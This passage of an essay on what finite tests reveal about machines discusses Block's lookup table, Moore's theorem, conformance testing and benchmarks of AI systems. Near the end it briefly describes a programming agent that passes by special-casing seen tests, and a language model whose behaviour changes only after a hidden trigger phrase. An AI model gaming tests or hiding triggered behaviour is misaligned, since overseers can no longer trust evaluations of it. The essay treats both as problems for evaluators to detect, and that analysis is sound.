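Intelligence is therefore more than the capacity to converse sensibly. Block supports the last premise by noting that the programmers thought of every reply. If the machine makes a pun, the credit belongs to the programmer who wrote it. He adds that a machine with the same table would be just as unintelligent if it had arisen by cosmic accident, because its processing would be just as simple.

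Block's argument depends on the machine being capable, since a machine that couldn't converse would be no counterexample. He contrasts it with a two-way radio, which gives sensible replies only because someone at the other end hears the questions. His machine needs nobody once the conversation has started. For an hour, a tree of Aunt Bertha's replies behaves as she would, so any task score based on conversations of that length would be the same for both. Someone who defines capability by behaviour can therefore accept Block's conclusion and add that an unintelligent machine can be very capable.

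McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, disputes the premise that the machine isn't intelligent. Suppose a program simulates Aunt Bertha's mind, and an automatic procedure converts it into a table of everything it would say in an hour. Programmers often speed up software in a similar way, by replacing calculations with stored results. McDermott argues that if we credit the original program with mental states, we should credit the converted version with them too. Block could answer that the conversion preserves behaviour, but that they disagree about whether it preserves anything else. Any thinking the replies required may have happened during the conversion.

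### The size of the table

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible conversations of 1,000 tokens is

50,000^1,000 ≈ 10^4,699.

The tree needs fewer entries than this because it stores only one reply to each input. If the judge supplies half of the tokens, there are still 50,000^500, or about 10^2,349, possible input sequences. Most of them are gibberish, but the machine has to respond sensibly to those too.

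Other ways of counting also give enormous numbers. Block considers an estimate of 10^1,500 for an hour's conversation, based on 100 sentences with 10^15 meaningful possibilities for each. McDermott allows the judge up to 500 characters per turn, mostly common words, and arrives at about 10^367 possible inputs for a single turn. Fifty turns then give more than 10^18,000 possible conversations. (His own total of 10^17,500 is slightly too low for these figures.)

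Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible. His opponents make a claim about what intelligence is, and a single conceivable counterexample refutes such a claim, even if it is physically impossible to build. He also suggests that the machine might be physically possible if matter were infinitely divisible, or if programmers found enough tricks for shortening the table. McDermott objects that nobody has shown how to shorten the table substantially without serious research on language and reasoning, and that the resulting program might no longer be obviously unintelligent.

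### Adding twenty numbers

Levesque's *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* replaces conversation with arithmetic, which is easier to analyse. A person who can't add sits in a room and receives lists of twenty ten-digit numbers. She has a book that contains the sum of every possible list, so she can look up each answer. Levesque accepts that she isn't adding. But the book would need 10^200 entries, and he puts the number of atoms in the universe at about 10^100. A shorter book with 10^20 of the answers would be useless, because the chance that it contained the sum of a random list would be 1 in 10^180.

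Book B is the size of a pamphlet. It contains a table of single-digit sums and instructions for carrying and for working through the columns from right to left. Levesque says that someone who memorises Book B has learned to add, even if she has never heard of addition.

Levesque also considers a device that stores the sum of every pair of ten-digit numbers, which takes 10^20 entries and is about the most that anyone could build. A person who uses it to work through a list of twenty numbers is still adding, because she breaks the problem into parts and combines the results. If her only job were to add two ten-digit numbers, she could look up the answer, and he would say she wasn't adding.

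Levesque thus accepts that a machine with a complete table wouldn't be intelligent, but denies that we can learn anything about real systems from a merely conceivable table. He claims that in practice nobody can produce the right sums for long lists without adding. The calculation of size supports only part of this claim, because it rules out Book A but not every other method that someone might not want to call addition. Levesque deals with those methods by proposing to call any self-contained procedure "addition" if it takes the numbers apart and works, or could easily be made to work, for lists of any length. This is reasonable for sums, but his only argument about conversation is that it is much more complex than adding and so must be harder to fake.

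### Testing for memorisation

Shieber argues that a judge can rule out a memorised tree without looking inside the machine. He compares the Turing test to an *interactive proof*, a computer science method in which someone checks a claim by asking random questions.

Suppose a man claims that two large networks of points and lines differ in structure, so that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. A verifier secretly picks one network at random, shuffles its labels and asks him which one it is. If the networks differ, he can answer correctly every time, given enough computing power. If they don't, he can only guess, and his chance of being right k times in a row is 1/2ᵏ.

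In the same way, a judge could draw k conversations at random from all possible ones. Shieber says a machine has a general capacity to converse if it would reply sensibly in more than half of all possible conversations. If it would manage less than half, the probability that it succeeds in over three quarters of the sample is less than e^(−k/16). This is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and 1 in 140 million for 300. (Shieber gives 1 in 10 billion for 300, which doesn't match his formula.)

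A machine that relied on memorised conversations would therefore have to store about half of all possible ones, and their number grows exponentially with length. Shieber (2006), in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*, compares this with an estimate that the universe can hold about 10^120 bits, which he generously raises to 10^200. English carries about 5 bits per word, so conversations of around 140 words, which take less than a minute at a normal speaking rate, are already too numerous to store.

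Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, refines the estimate:

| Memorising machine | Longest test it could pass |
|---|---|
| As large as the universe, with one bit in each of the smallest volumes physics recognises | about 37 seconds |
| The same density, but small enough for signals to cross it in time | about 27 seconds |
| One mile in radius, with a trillion bits per cubic centimetre | 5.6 seconds |

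Making the universe ten times wider would multiply the storage by 1,000, which is enough for only ten more bits of conversation, or 0.6 seconds.

Shieber agrees with Block that a memorising machine is logically possible. He changes the definition Block attacks so that it requires the capacity to converse without storage that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Block's machine doesn't meet this condition, but any physically possible machine that passes enough tests of a minute or more almost certainly does.

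Block anticipated such a condition, and he replies that anyone who adds it has conceded his point, because a limit on storage is a fact about the inside of the machine. He is right about the definition. But Shieber's argument concerns evidence, and it shows that a judge can learn this fact from behaviour if she also knows some physics. She couldn't do so without a limit on the machine's size, because no finite experiment can distinguish a machine from every other possible machine, as Edward Moore proved in 1956.

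The argument also requires the judge to choose from a wide range of conversations. If she always picked from the same 1,000, a small table would be enough. Shieber acknowledges that the argument doesn't exclude a machine that secretly relays the questions to a person.

Shieber claims only that Block's example doesn't show that a machine can pass without being intelligent. He doesn't claim to prove that a machine that passes is intelligent. Block has other examples that need no exponential storage, such as a computer that calculates the movements of every particle in a person's body and so replies exactly as that person would. In 1981 Block thought this computer was arguably unintelligent too, but Shieber reports that Block later said the claim went too far.

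### Trees and transition tables

Levesque's and Shieber's calculations both apply to tables with a separate entry for every possible input or every history. A table of this kind that tracks parity for up to n symbols has 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2 entries, which is more than 10^60 for 200 symbols. However large n is, the table has no entry for symbol n + 1, so its behaviour over unbounded interaction differs from the parity machine's.

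Another kind of table lists the machine's transitions. For the parity machine it has four rows:

| Number of 1s so far | Next input | New number of 1s | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0 | Even | 0 |
| Even | 1 | Odd | 1 |
| Odd | 0 | Odd | 1 |
| Odd | 1 | Even | 0 |

A machine that looks up each reaction in this table can go on for ever, because it keeps returning to the same rows.

We can turn the tree into the transition table by linking its ends back to earlier points. An end that follows an even number of 1s must link to the start, and one that follows an odd number must link to the point reached after a single 1. If every end led to the start, the machine's state would no longer show whether the first ten symbols contained an odd number of 1s. Merging all the points from which the machine would respond identically to every further input then leaves only two states.

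Unbounded interaction therefore undermines the premise that Block's machine has the capacity to converse, but only if its table is a finite tree. McDermott also observes that Block's example needs a fixed time limit. Block replies that people have limits too, since few could pass a test that lasted ninety years. He agrees that death and fatigue are incidental, and that our way of understanding language could continue indefinitely. But he points out that separating this understanding from whatever interferes with it requires a theory of how the mind works inside.

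His other reply is that a machine could store conversations that loop back to their beginnings after, say, 1,000 years. If human memory can't hold more than 200 years of conversation, such a machine could perhaps do as well as a person for ever. Like the four-row table, it would reuse its entries.

Addition shows how much smaller a table can be when its entries are reused. Suppose the digits of twenty numbers arrive one at a time, column by column from the right, with a marker after each column. The machine stores only the column's running total, including the carry, and this total never exceeds 199. With 200 states and 11 possible inputs, its transition table has 2,200 rows. At each marker it outputs the last digit of the total and carries the rest, and extra markers at the end make it output any remaining digits. This table works for twenty numbers of any length, while Book A needs 10^200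 entries for numbers of ten digits. By Levesque's standard, someone who follows the table is adding, even though she only looks up rows. This suggests that Block's machine seems unintelligent because it has to store every case separately, rather than because it uses a table.

Transition tables can also be enormous. A fixed language model is equivalent to a finite-state transducer, so it has a transition table too. If the model is deterministic and its next token depends only on the last 1,000 tokens, the table needs about 10^4,699 rows, one for each possible sequence of 1,000 tokens. This equals the number of conversations calculated above, but unlike the tree, the table would reproduce the model's behaviour exactly without any time limit. Block could therefore use the table as his example instead.

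No finite table is enough for behaviours that require unlimited memory, such as reporting whether a stream has contained more 1s than 0s. Block also allows for tables that grow forever, either because the programmers keep adding to the tape or because the tape happens to extend itself. A growing table can contain every correct reaction, as can the tables that a machine could receive as advice, but it may be impossible for anyone to produce it.

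### Recovering a model of the environment

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem that seems to bear on whether a very competent system could be as empty as Block's machine. The theorem concerns an agent in an environment with finitely many states, where the agent can always see the current state and can reach every state from every other. Each action leads from one state to another with a probability P that never changes.

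An evaluator gives the agent goals with up to n steps, including goals that it can achieve in either of two ways. The agent counts as competent if its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The theorem states that the agent's policy alone is then enough to estimate every P with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For example, suppose P is 0.3 and the agent is guaranteed to do only half as well as possible. The largest possible error is about 0.09 for goals of up to 100 steps and 0.009 for goals of up to 10,000 steps. Even a mediocre agent therefore reveals an accurate model if it can pursue long enough goals.

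The proof relies on either-or choices. Suppose a lever lights a lamp with a probability of 0.3, which the evaluator doesn't know. She asks the agent to press either a red button or a blue one and then pull the lever 100 times. If it pressed red, it succeeds if the lamp lights at least r times. If it pressed blue, it succeeds if the lamp lights fewer than r times. The better choice is red if r is 30 or less and blue if r is 31 or more. By trying every value of r and noting where the agent switches, she can infer that the probability is about 0.3.

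This doesn't work for agents that pursue goals only for the next step. Such an agent's choice between two levers may show which is more likely to light the lamp, but both probabilities could be close to 0 or close to 1. Richens and colleagues prove that one can't derive a useful limit on any single probability from the agent's policy.

They also tested a simplified version of their procedure on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about these agents. The procedure still recovered the probabilities with low average error, which fell as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

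However, the theorem doesn't refute Block's argument. A table could have 100 rows, one for each value of r from 1 to 100, with red in the first 30 and blue in the rest. The evaluator can recover the probability of 0.3 from this table just as well as from an agent that stores the number and calculates its choices. Since the procedure uses only the policy, it always gives the same result for two systems with the same policy. That result would show that the table is intelligent only if encoding the right information were enough for intelligence, which Block denies. Richens and colleagues say they proved that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

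They also write that a competent agent must have "learned" its model. The table didn't learn anything, though whoever compiled it must have known how the lamp behaves or been extremely lucky. The theorem does establish that a table can't achieve a wide range of long goals without containing accurate information about its environment, but the table may be unable to apply that information to a new goal. If the evaluator changes the number of pulls to 200, an agent that stores the probability can calculate that it should switch after r = 60, but the table has no row for 200 pulls. She can discover this difference by giving both systems the new goal.

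### What equal behaviour leaves out

A purely behavioural definition must count a lookup table as equally capable as the system it copies if the table gives all the same reactions. This is the right result for a user who wants only the reactions, but the definition leaves out how the system works, what resources it needs to run and how it acquired its behaviour.

The internal process matters when someone wants to change the system. To swap 0 and 1 in the parity machine's outputs, they have to edit four entries in its transition table, compared with 2,097,150 in a tree that lasts for 20 symbols. The two systems behave identically for 20 symbols, but if each edit counts separately, a measure that discounts large modifications can give them very different scores.

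The resources a system uses affect its behaviour only by causing delay, and two systems can reply equally fast while one uses a million times as much memory or energy. A definition needs an explicit limit on resources to distinguish them, such as the size limits that Wiedermann and van Leeuwen place on the members of a lineage.

The same four-row parity table could come from a programmer, from training on examples or from chance. It would behave the same way in each case, so Chollet's measure can't rely on behaviour alone.

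## What a finite test shows about endless behaviour

Comparing a lookup table with the system it copies is easy if we already know that the two behave identically. An evaluator with two real machines has to find this out by testing them, and she can send only finitely many symbols. Moore proved in 1956 that for any machine and any finite experiment, some machine that behaves differently would have given the same results. *Conformance Testing*, by Lee and Yannakakis, traces the study of such tests back to Moore's paper on "gedanken-experiments", or thought experiments, with machines whose insides the experimenter cannot see.

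### A machine that departs after the test

Suppose the first machine has n states and the longest run in the experiment has N inputs. The second machine copies the first one's reactions and counts its own inputs. After N inputs, it swaps 0 and 1 in every later output. No run in the experiment goes past N inputs, so both machines give identical results, but their outputs differ from the next symbol on. The second machine stores the first one's state and a count from 0 to N, which takes at most n(N + 1) states.

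An evaluator who picks each input after seeing the previous output does no better, because she would make the same choices with either machine. Restarting the machine doesn't help either, since she can learn nothing about the eleventh symbol from a million runs of ten. Similarly, the three-step machine passes every parity test of up to three symbols.

A machine like this is also simple to build, since a 20-bit counter can count past a million. The evaluator usually has good reason to think nobody added such a counter, but that reason comes from what she knows about the machine's design or history, because the outputs fit both machines equally well.

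### Limiting the number of states

Moore's theorem no longer applies if the evaluator knows how many states the machine can have. Suppose one machine has at most m states and another at most n. If they behave differently at all, some input of at most m + n − 1 symbols makes them give different outputs.

To see why, put all the states of both machines into one list, and group together any states that give the same outputs on every input of length k. When k is 0, all the states are in one group. As k increases, groups can split but never merge. If increasing k by one splits no group, no group will ever split again, because a state's outputs on a longer input depend only on its first output and on the group of the state it moves to. There can be at most m + n groups, so there are at most m + n − 1 splits.

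If two machines with two states each ever produce different outputs for the same input, they do so within the first three symbols of some input. An evaluator who knows that a machine has no more than two states can therefore identify its behaviour by restarting it for each of the eight strings of three symbols and recording every output. This is why the number of two-state behaviours was 148 after three steps and still 148 after four.

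The number of strings to test becomes a problem as the machines get larger. Telling apart two machines with ten states each may take a string of 19 symbols, and there are 524,288 binary strings of that length. With 100 states each, it may take 199 symbols, and there are about 8 × 10⁵⁹ strings of that length.

Lee and Yannakakis list other assumptions that such tests usually need. The machine must not change during the experiment, and its specification must allow the tester to get from any state to any other. Many methods also assume a reset that always works. Without one, a tester may be unable to learn the full behaviour of even a three-state machine. Suppose that a first input of 0 makes the machine output only 0s from then on, while a first input of 1 makes it echo whatever it receives. With a single copy and no reset, the tester can observe only one of these two behaviours.

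### The test suites of Vasilevskii and Chow

An evaluator often has a specification, which is a full description of how the machine should behave, and wants to know whether the machine matches it. In the 1970s M. P. Vasilevskii and Tsun Chow independently showed that she needn't try every string. Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues (2026), in *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata*, describe the resulting W-method. Each test consists of three strings joined together:

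1. a string that should bring the machine to a particular state, with one such string for every state in the specification;
2. any string of up to k + 1 symbols;
3. a string that separates two states by producing different outputs from them.

Here k is the number of states the machine may have beyond those in the specification. If the machine stays within this limit and passes every test, it matches the specification on inputs of any length.

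For the parity machine, the empty string leads to the state "even" and a 1 leads to "odd". A single 0 separates the two states, because the output is 0 from "even" and 1 from "odd". If the machine has no extra states, the method yields only three tests, 00, 100 and 110, after we remove any test that is the beginning of another. The outputs should be 00, 111 and 100. The second output in the second test shows that a 1 has taken the machine to a new state, and the last 0 of each test shows where the transition before it led. The three tests contain eight symbols in total and establish as much as all eight strings of length three, which contain 24.

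Every extra state doubles the number of tests for the parity machine. *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022) shows that, in general, the number grows at most in proportion to n²pᵏ⁺¹, where n is the number of states in the specification, p the number of possible inputs and k the number of extra states. A larger specification is therefore manageable, but allowing for more extra states can require far more tests. With 13 possible inputs, allowing five more can multiply the number of tests by 371,293.

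A small limit on extra states is hard to justify. Vaandrager and Melse (2024), in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*, note that each additional yes-or-no variable in a program can double its number of states. Frederick Hennie asked in 1964 for practical tests that would still work if the number of states rose appreciably. Vaandrager and Melse limit how far away the extra states are instead of how many there are. They prove that the same tests catch every faulty machine in which each state lies within k symbols of a state that the first strings reach.

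The three-step machine has four more states than the parity machine, so the original guarantee requires k = 4 and 48 tests. But every state of the three-step machine is at most two symbols from the state reached by the empty string or by 1, so the new guarantee applies with k = 2, and 12 tests are enough.

| Value of k | Tests for the parity machine | Symbols sent | Most states under the original guarantee | Most states if all lie within k symbols |
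|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 48 | 320 | 6 | 47 |
| 10 | 3,072 | 38,912 | 12 | 3,071 |
| 20 | 3,145,728 | 71,303,168 | 22 | 3,145,727 |

Vaandrager and Melse give a practical example, a model of the software that manages internet connections on a server. The model has 55 states and 13 inputs, and tests with k = 2 cover faulty versions with up to 9,309 states. They also show that three newer methods, which satisfy the original guarantee, can miss faults that the new guarantee covers.

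This is a large improvement for faults close to normal operation. It doesn't help with the machine from the proof of Moore's theorem, whose changed outputs begin only after N symbols. The number of tests also still grows exponentially with the distance they cover.

### The combination lock

Moore's example of a machine that is hard to test was a combination lock. Suppose a lock has a secret sequence of 40 bits. It counts how many correct bits it has received in a row and goes back to the start after a wrong one. It outputs 1 when it receives the fortieth correct bit and 0 at every other step. The lock needs only 40 states, and until someone enters the combination, it behaves exactly like a machine that always outputs 0.

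The zero machine has one state, so if the two machines differ, some input of at most 40 + 1 − 1 = 40 symbols will reveal the difference. But there are 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, strings of that length, and only one of them opens the lock. At 1,000 tries per second, trying them all would take about 35 years. The W-method doesn't save any work here, because with the zero machine as the specification and 39 extra states allowed, its tests are exactly these 1.1 trillion strings. Running the tries together into one long stream saves some symbols, but each new symbol still completes at most one new combination.

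A long series of failures is therefore weak evidence that there is no combination. Suppose the evaluator initially thinks she is equally likely to have a lock or a zero machine. She tries a billion different combinations and gets only 0s. Since she has covered less than 0.1% of the possibilities, the probability that she has a lock falls only from 50% to 49.98%.

If she could see the lock's count after each bit, she would need at most 41 tries, because she would learn one more bit of the combination from each failed try and enter them all on the last. She could work out the combination one bit at a time instead of searching through whole combinations. Lee and Yannakakis discuss machines that report their current state on request, which makes testing much easier in general.

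A language model could change its behaviour, or show some ability, only after receiving one particular phrase. Even if that phrase were only three tokens long, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would allow 125 trillion possibilities, so random prompts would almost certainly not include it.

### Angluin's learning algorithm

An evaluator without a specification may want to work out the machine's whole transition table from its reactions. Angluin (1987), in *Learning Regular Sets from Queries and Counterexamples*, showed that this is possible with two kinds of question. Her algorithm, L*, was designed for machines that accept or reject strings. As Worrell (2017) describes in *Exactly Learning Regular Languages with Membership and Equivalence Queries*, a membership question asks whether the machine accepts a given string, and an equivalence question asks whether a complete hypothesis is correct.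 If the hypothesis is wrong, the answer includes a string on which it and the machine disagree.

For a transducer, the first kind of question becomes "What is the last output on this string?" Suppose the learner is studying the parity machine. She begins with the empty string and asks what the machine outputs if a 0 or a 1 follows. The answers are 0 and 1. After a 0 the answers are the same, so she assumes that the machine is still in the same state. After a 1 they are reversed, so she records a second state. She then asks the same questions after 10 and after 11. The answers after 10 match the second state, and those after 11 match the first, so she has a complete table with two states after asking about only ten strings.

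If she had been studying the three-step machine, she would have received the same ten answers, because none of the strings is longer than three symbols, and her hypothesis would again have been the parity machine. Only the equivalence question distinguishes the two cases. For the three-step machine, the answer might be the string 1000, on which her hypothesis outputs 1 and the machine outputs 0. She records this counterexample, finds more states and tries again. Each counterexample leads to at least one new state, so for a machine with n states she needs at most n equivalence questions.

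The combination lock shows how much these answers can help the learner. At first she sees only 0s and proposes the zero machine. An answer that corrects her must contain the combination, which she might otherwise have needed a trillion tries to find. L* is fast because it assumes that someone or something can supply this information.

A real device can't answer an equivalence question. Kocsis and colleagues explain that researchers usually replace the question with conformance testing, using the hypothesis as the specification and the device as the machine under test. The learner must then again assume a limit on the device's number of states. A learner can form a good guess about a device's whole behaviour from its reactions, but confirming that guess is as hard as before.

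Random testing is another substitute. Angluin's *Queries and Concept Learning* (1987) compares equivalence questions with a standard that requires only a probably approximately correct hypothesis. If a hypothesis is wrong on at least 1% of the strings drawn from some distribution, it has less than a 1% chance of passing 459 independent random tests from that distribution. Shieber's argument against memorising machines uses the same kind of reasoning, and so do estimates of universal intelligence from randomly sampled environments.

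This guarantee doesn't require a limit on states, but it holds only for the chosen distribution. If every string of 40 bits is equally likely, the zero machine is an almost perfect hypothesis for the lock, because it is wrong on one string in 1.1 trillion. Any distribution over finite strings also gives very long ones little weight. For example, if a test has a one-in-ten chance of ending after each symbol, only about one in 38,000 lasts for more than 100 symbols, so a machine that works correctly for only the first 100 symbols would almost always pass.

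### "Can", "cannot" and "always"

A finite test supports some claims much better than others. If a machine outputs a 1 during the test, the evaluator knows for certain that it can, but if it doesn't, she can't conclude that it never will.

| Claim about a machine | Can one finite run prove it? | Can one finite run refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| It outputs a 1 on some input | Yes | No |
| It never outputs a 1 | No | Yes |
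| It always reports the parity | No | Yes |
| If it receives 1s forever, it outputs infinitely many 1s | No | No |

The first claim is about at least one history, and the second and third are about all of them. A finite test can't settle the last claim on its own, because a machine that has output only 0s for a million steps could still start alternating, and one that has alternated for a million steps could stop. It can settle the claim if the number of states is limited. If a deterministic machine has at most k states and receives only 1s, its first 2k − 1 outputs determine all the others. For a machine with two states, the outputs 1, 0, 1 show that it will alternate forever.

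One success shows that a system produced the right output, but it is weaker evidence of an ability because it may be a coincidence. Repeated trials help when the system involves chance, but only if the conditions stay the same and the trials are independent. After 300 successes in a row, a failure rate of 1% is still barely plausible, since a system with that rate would pass all 300 trials about 5% of the time. Even a very low failure rate matters over a long interaction. A system with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a mistake at each step has about a 37% chance of completing 1,000 steps without one.

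Knowing how a machine works can justify claims about every history. The parity machine starts in the right state, and in each of the four rows of its transition table, the output and the new state match the parity of the new number of 1s. It is therefore correct after one symbol, and if it is correct after any number of symbols, it is correct after the next. Checking the starting state and four rows thus proves that the machine is correct on every history, which no number of tests could prove.

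Inspecting a machine also has limits as a way to tell whether it will ever output a 1. For any finite-state machine, a program can find out by listing every state the machine can reach and checking whether any transition from those states outputs a 1. No program can find out for every Turing machine. If one could, we could use it to tell whether any given program halts, by modifying that program to output a 1 when it halts and never before. A fixed language model has a finite number of reachable states, but far too many to check one by one, so a proof that the model can't do something would have to rely on regularities in how it works.

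### Evaluations of current AI systems

Most benchmarks for language models count a single success on each question or the best of several attempts. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, argue that this measures the most a model can do and hides how often it fails at easy tasks. Their benchmark has 544 prompts in families of four closely related tasks, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. They tested 18 models.

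The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. Each also scored 100% on a measure that credits success in at least one of several attempts. When they had to be right consistently across repeated attempts and all the variants in a family, they averaged 85.8% (range 80.5% to 92.4%). Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. The 100% scores support claims that the models can do these tasks, and the consistency scores are a step towards measuring whether they always will.

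A single-try score doesn't determine how consistent a model is. A model that is always right on 97% of prompts and always wrong on the rest gets four correct answers in a row on 97% of prompts. A model with an independent 97% chance on every attempt does so on only 88.5%. The success rate also depends on how many correct answers in a row are required. With a 99% chance on each attempt, a model succeeds four times in a row 96% of the time, but 100 times in a row only 37% of the time. Kelly and colleagues call their lower measure a "reliability floor", though requiring more repetitions could lower it further.

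Kelly and colleagues started each family from a prompt that at least one model in a panel had failed at least once in four attempts, so the prompts aren't a random sample of easy tasks. They also restricted the benchmark to single exchanges so that the results would reflect the model rather than its tools. The benchmark therefore doesn't measure how a model's answer to the same question might change after a long conversation.

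*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of stability. Sampling stability means that a model performs similarly when it receives the same prompt again, and perturbation stability means that it does so when irrelevant details of the prompt change. The paper argues that if a model's results aren't stable, a benchmark can't predict its behaviour even within the narrow test environment. But stability isn't sufficient for prediction, since the combination lock is perfectly stable on nearly every input and on small changes to it. Confidence intervals, which Carro and colleagues include among good statistical practices, have a similar limit, because they describe uncertainty only about results under the test conditions.

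In *Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests*, Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026) call on evaluators to examine the sequence of actions that leads to a score. In one of their examples, two programming agents both make a piece of code pass all its tests, but one repairs the general fault while the other writes special cases for the tests it has seen. In another example, from robotics, researchers found that a simple oscillator that ignores its sensors could compete with trained controllers on standard walking benchmarks. The difference became obvious only when they added noise to the sensors, which made the trained controllers much worse while the oscillator kept working.

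Cherep and colleagues have also built a system that alters web pages before an AI agent sees them. In a test environment for online shopping, they varied prices, ratings and other signals to see which influenced the agents' choices. The agents were far more sensitive to these signals than human users were. This kind of experiment shows how an agent's choices depend on its inputs, which a count of completed purchases would miss.

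Cherep and colleagues define a behavioural test as a function of an agent's actions that gives different results for agents that differ in some property of interest, even if their scores are equal. By Moore's theorem, no finite set of recorded actions can do this for a property such as "never makes an unauthorised purchase", unless the evaluator limits which agents she considers. She also has to suspect that a signal matters before she can vary it. Cherep and colleagues accept that evidence of absence is hard to get, and they cite the primatologist Frans de Waal's warning that when researchers fail to find an ability in an animal, their method may be at fault.

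METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, summarises what a model can do by estimating the length of task at which it would succeed half the time, where length is the time skilled people take. Two models that both score two hours may still differ. One might always succeed at half of the two-hour tasks and always fail at the rest, while the other has an even chance at each. On a job made up of four such tasks, the second model would get everything right only one time in 16, while the first would always succeed if it can do all four tasks and always fail otherwise. The estimate also becomes less certain as models improve, because once a model completes nearly all the longest tasks, there are too few failures to show where its success rate falls to half.
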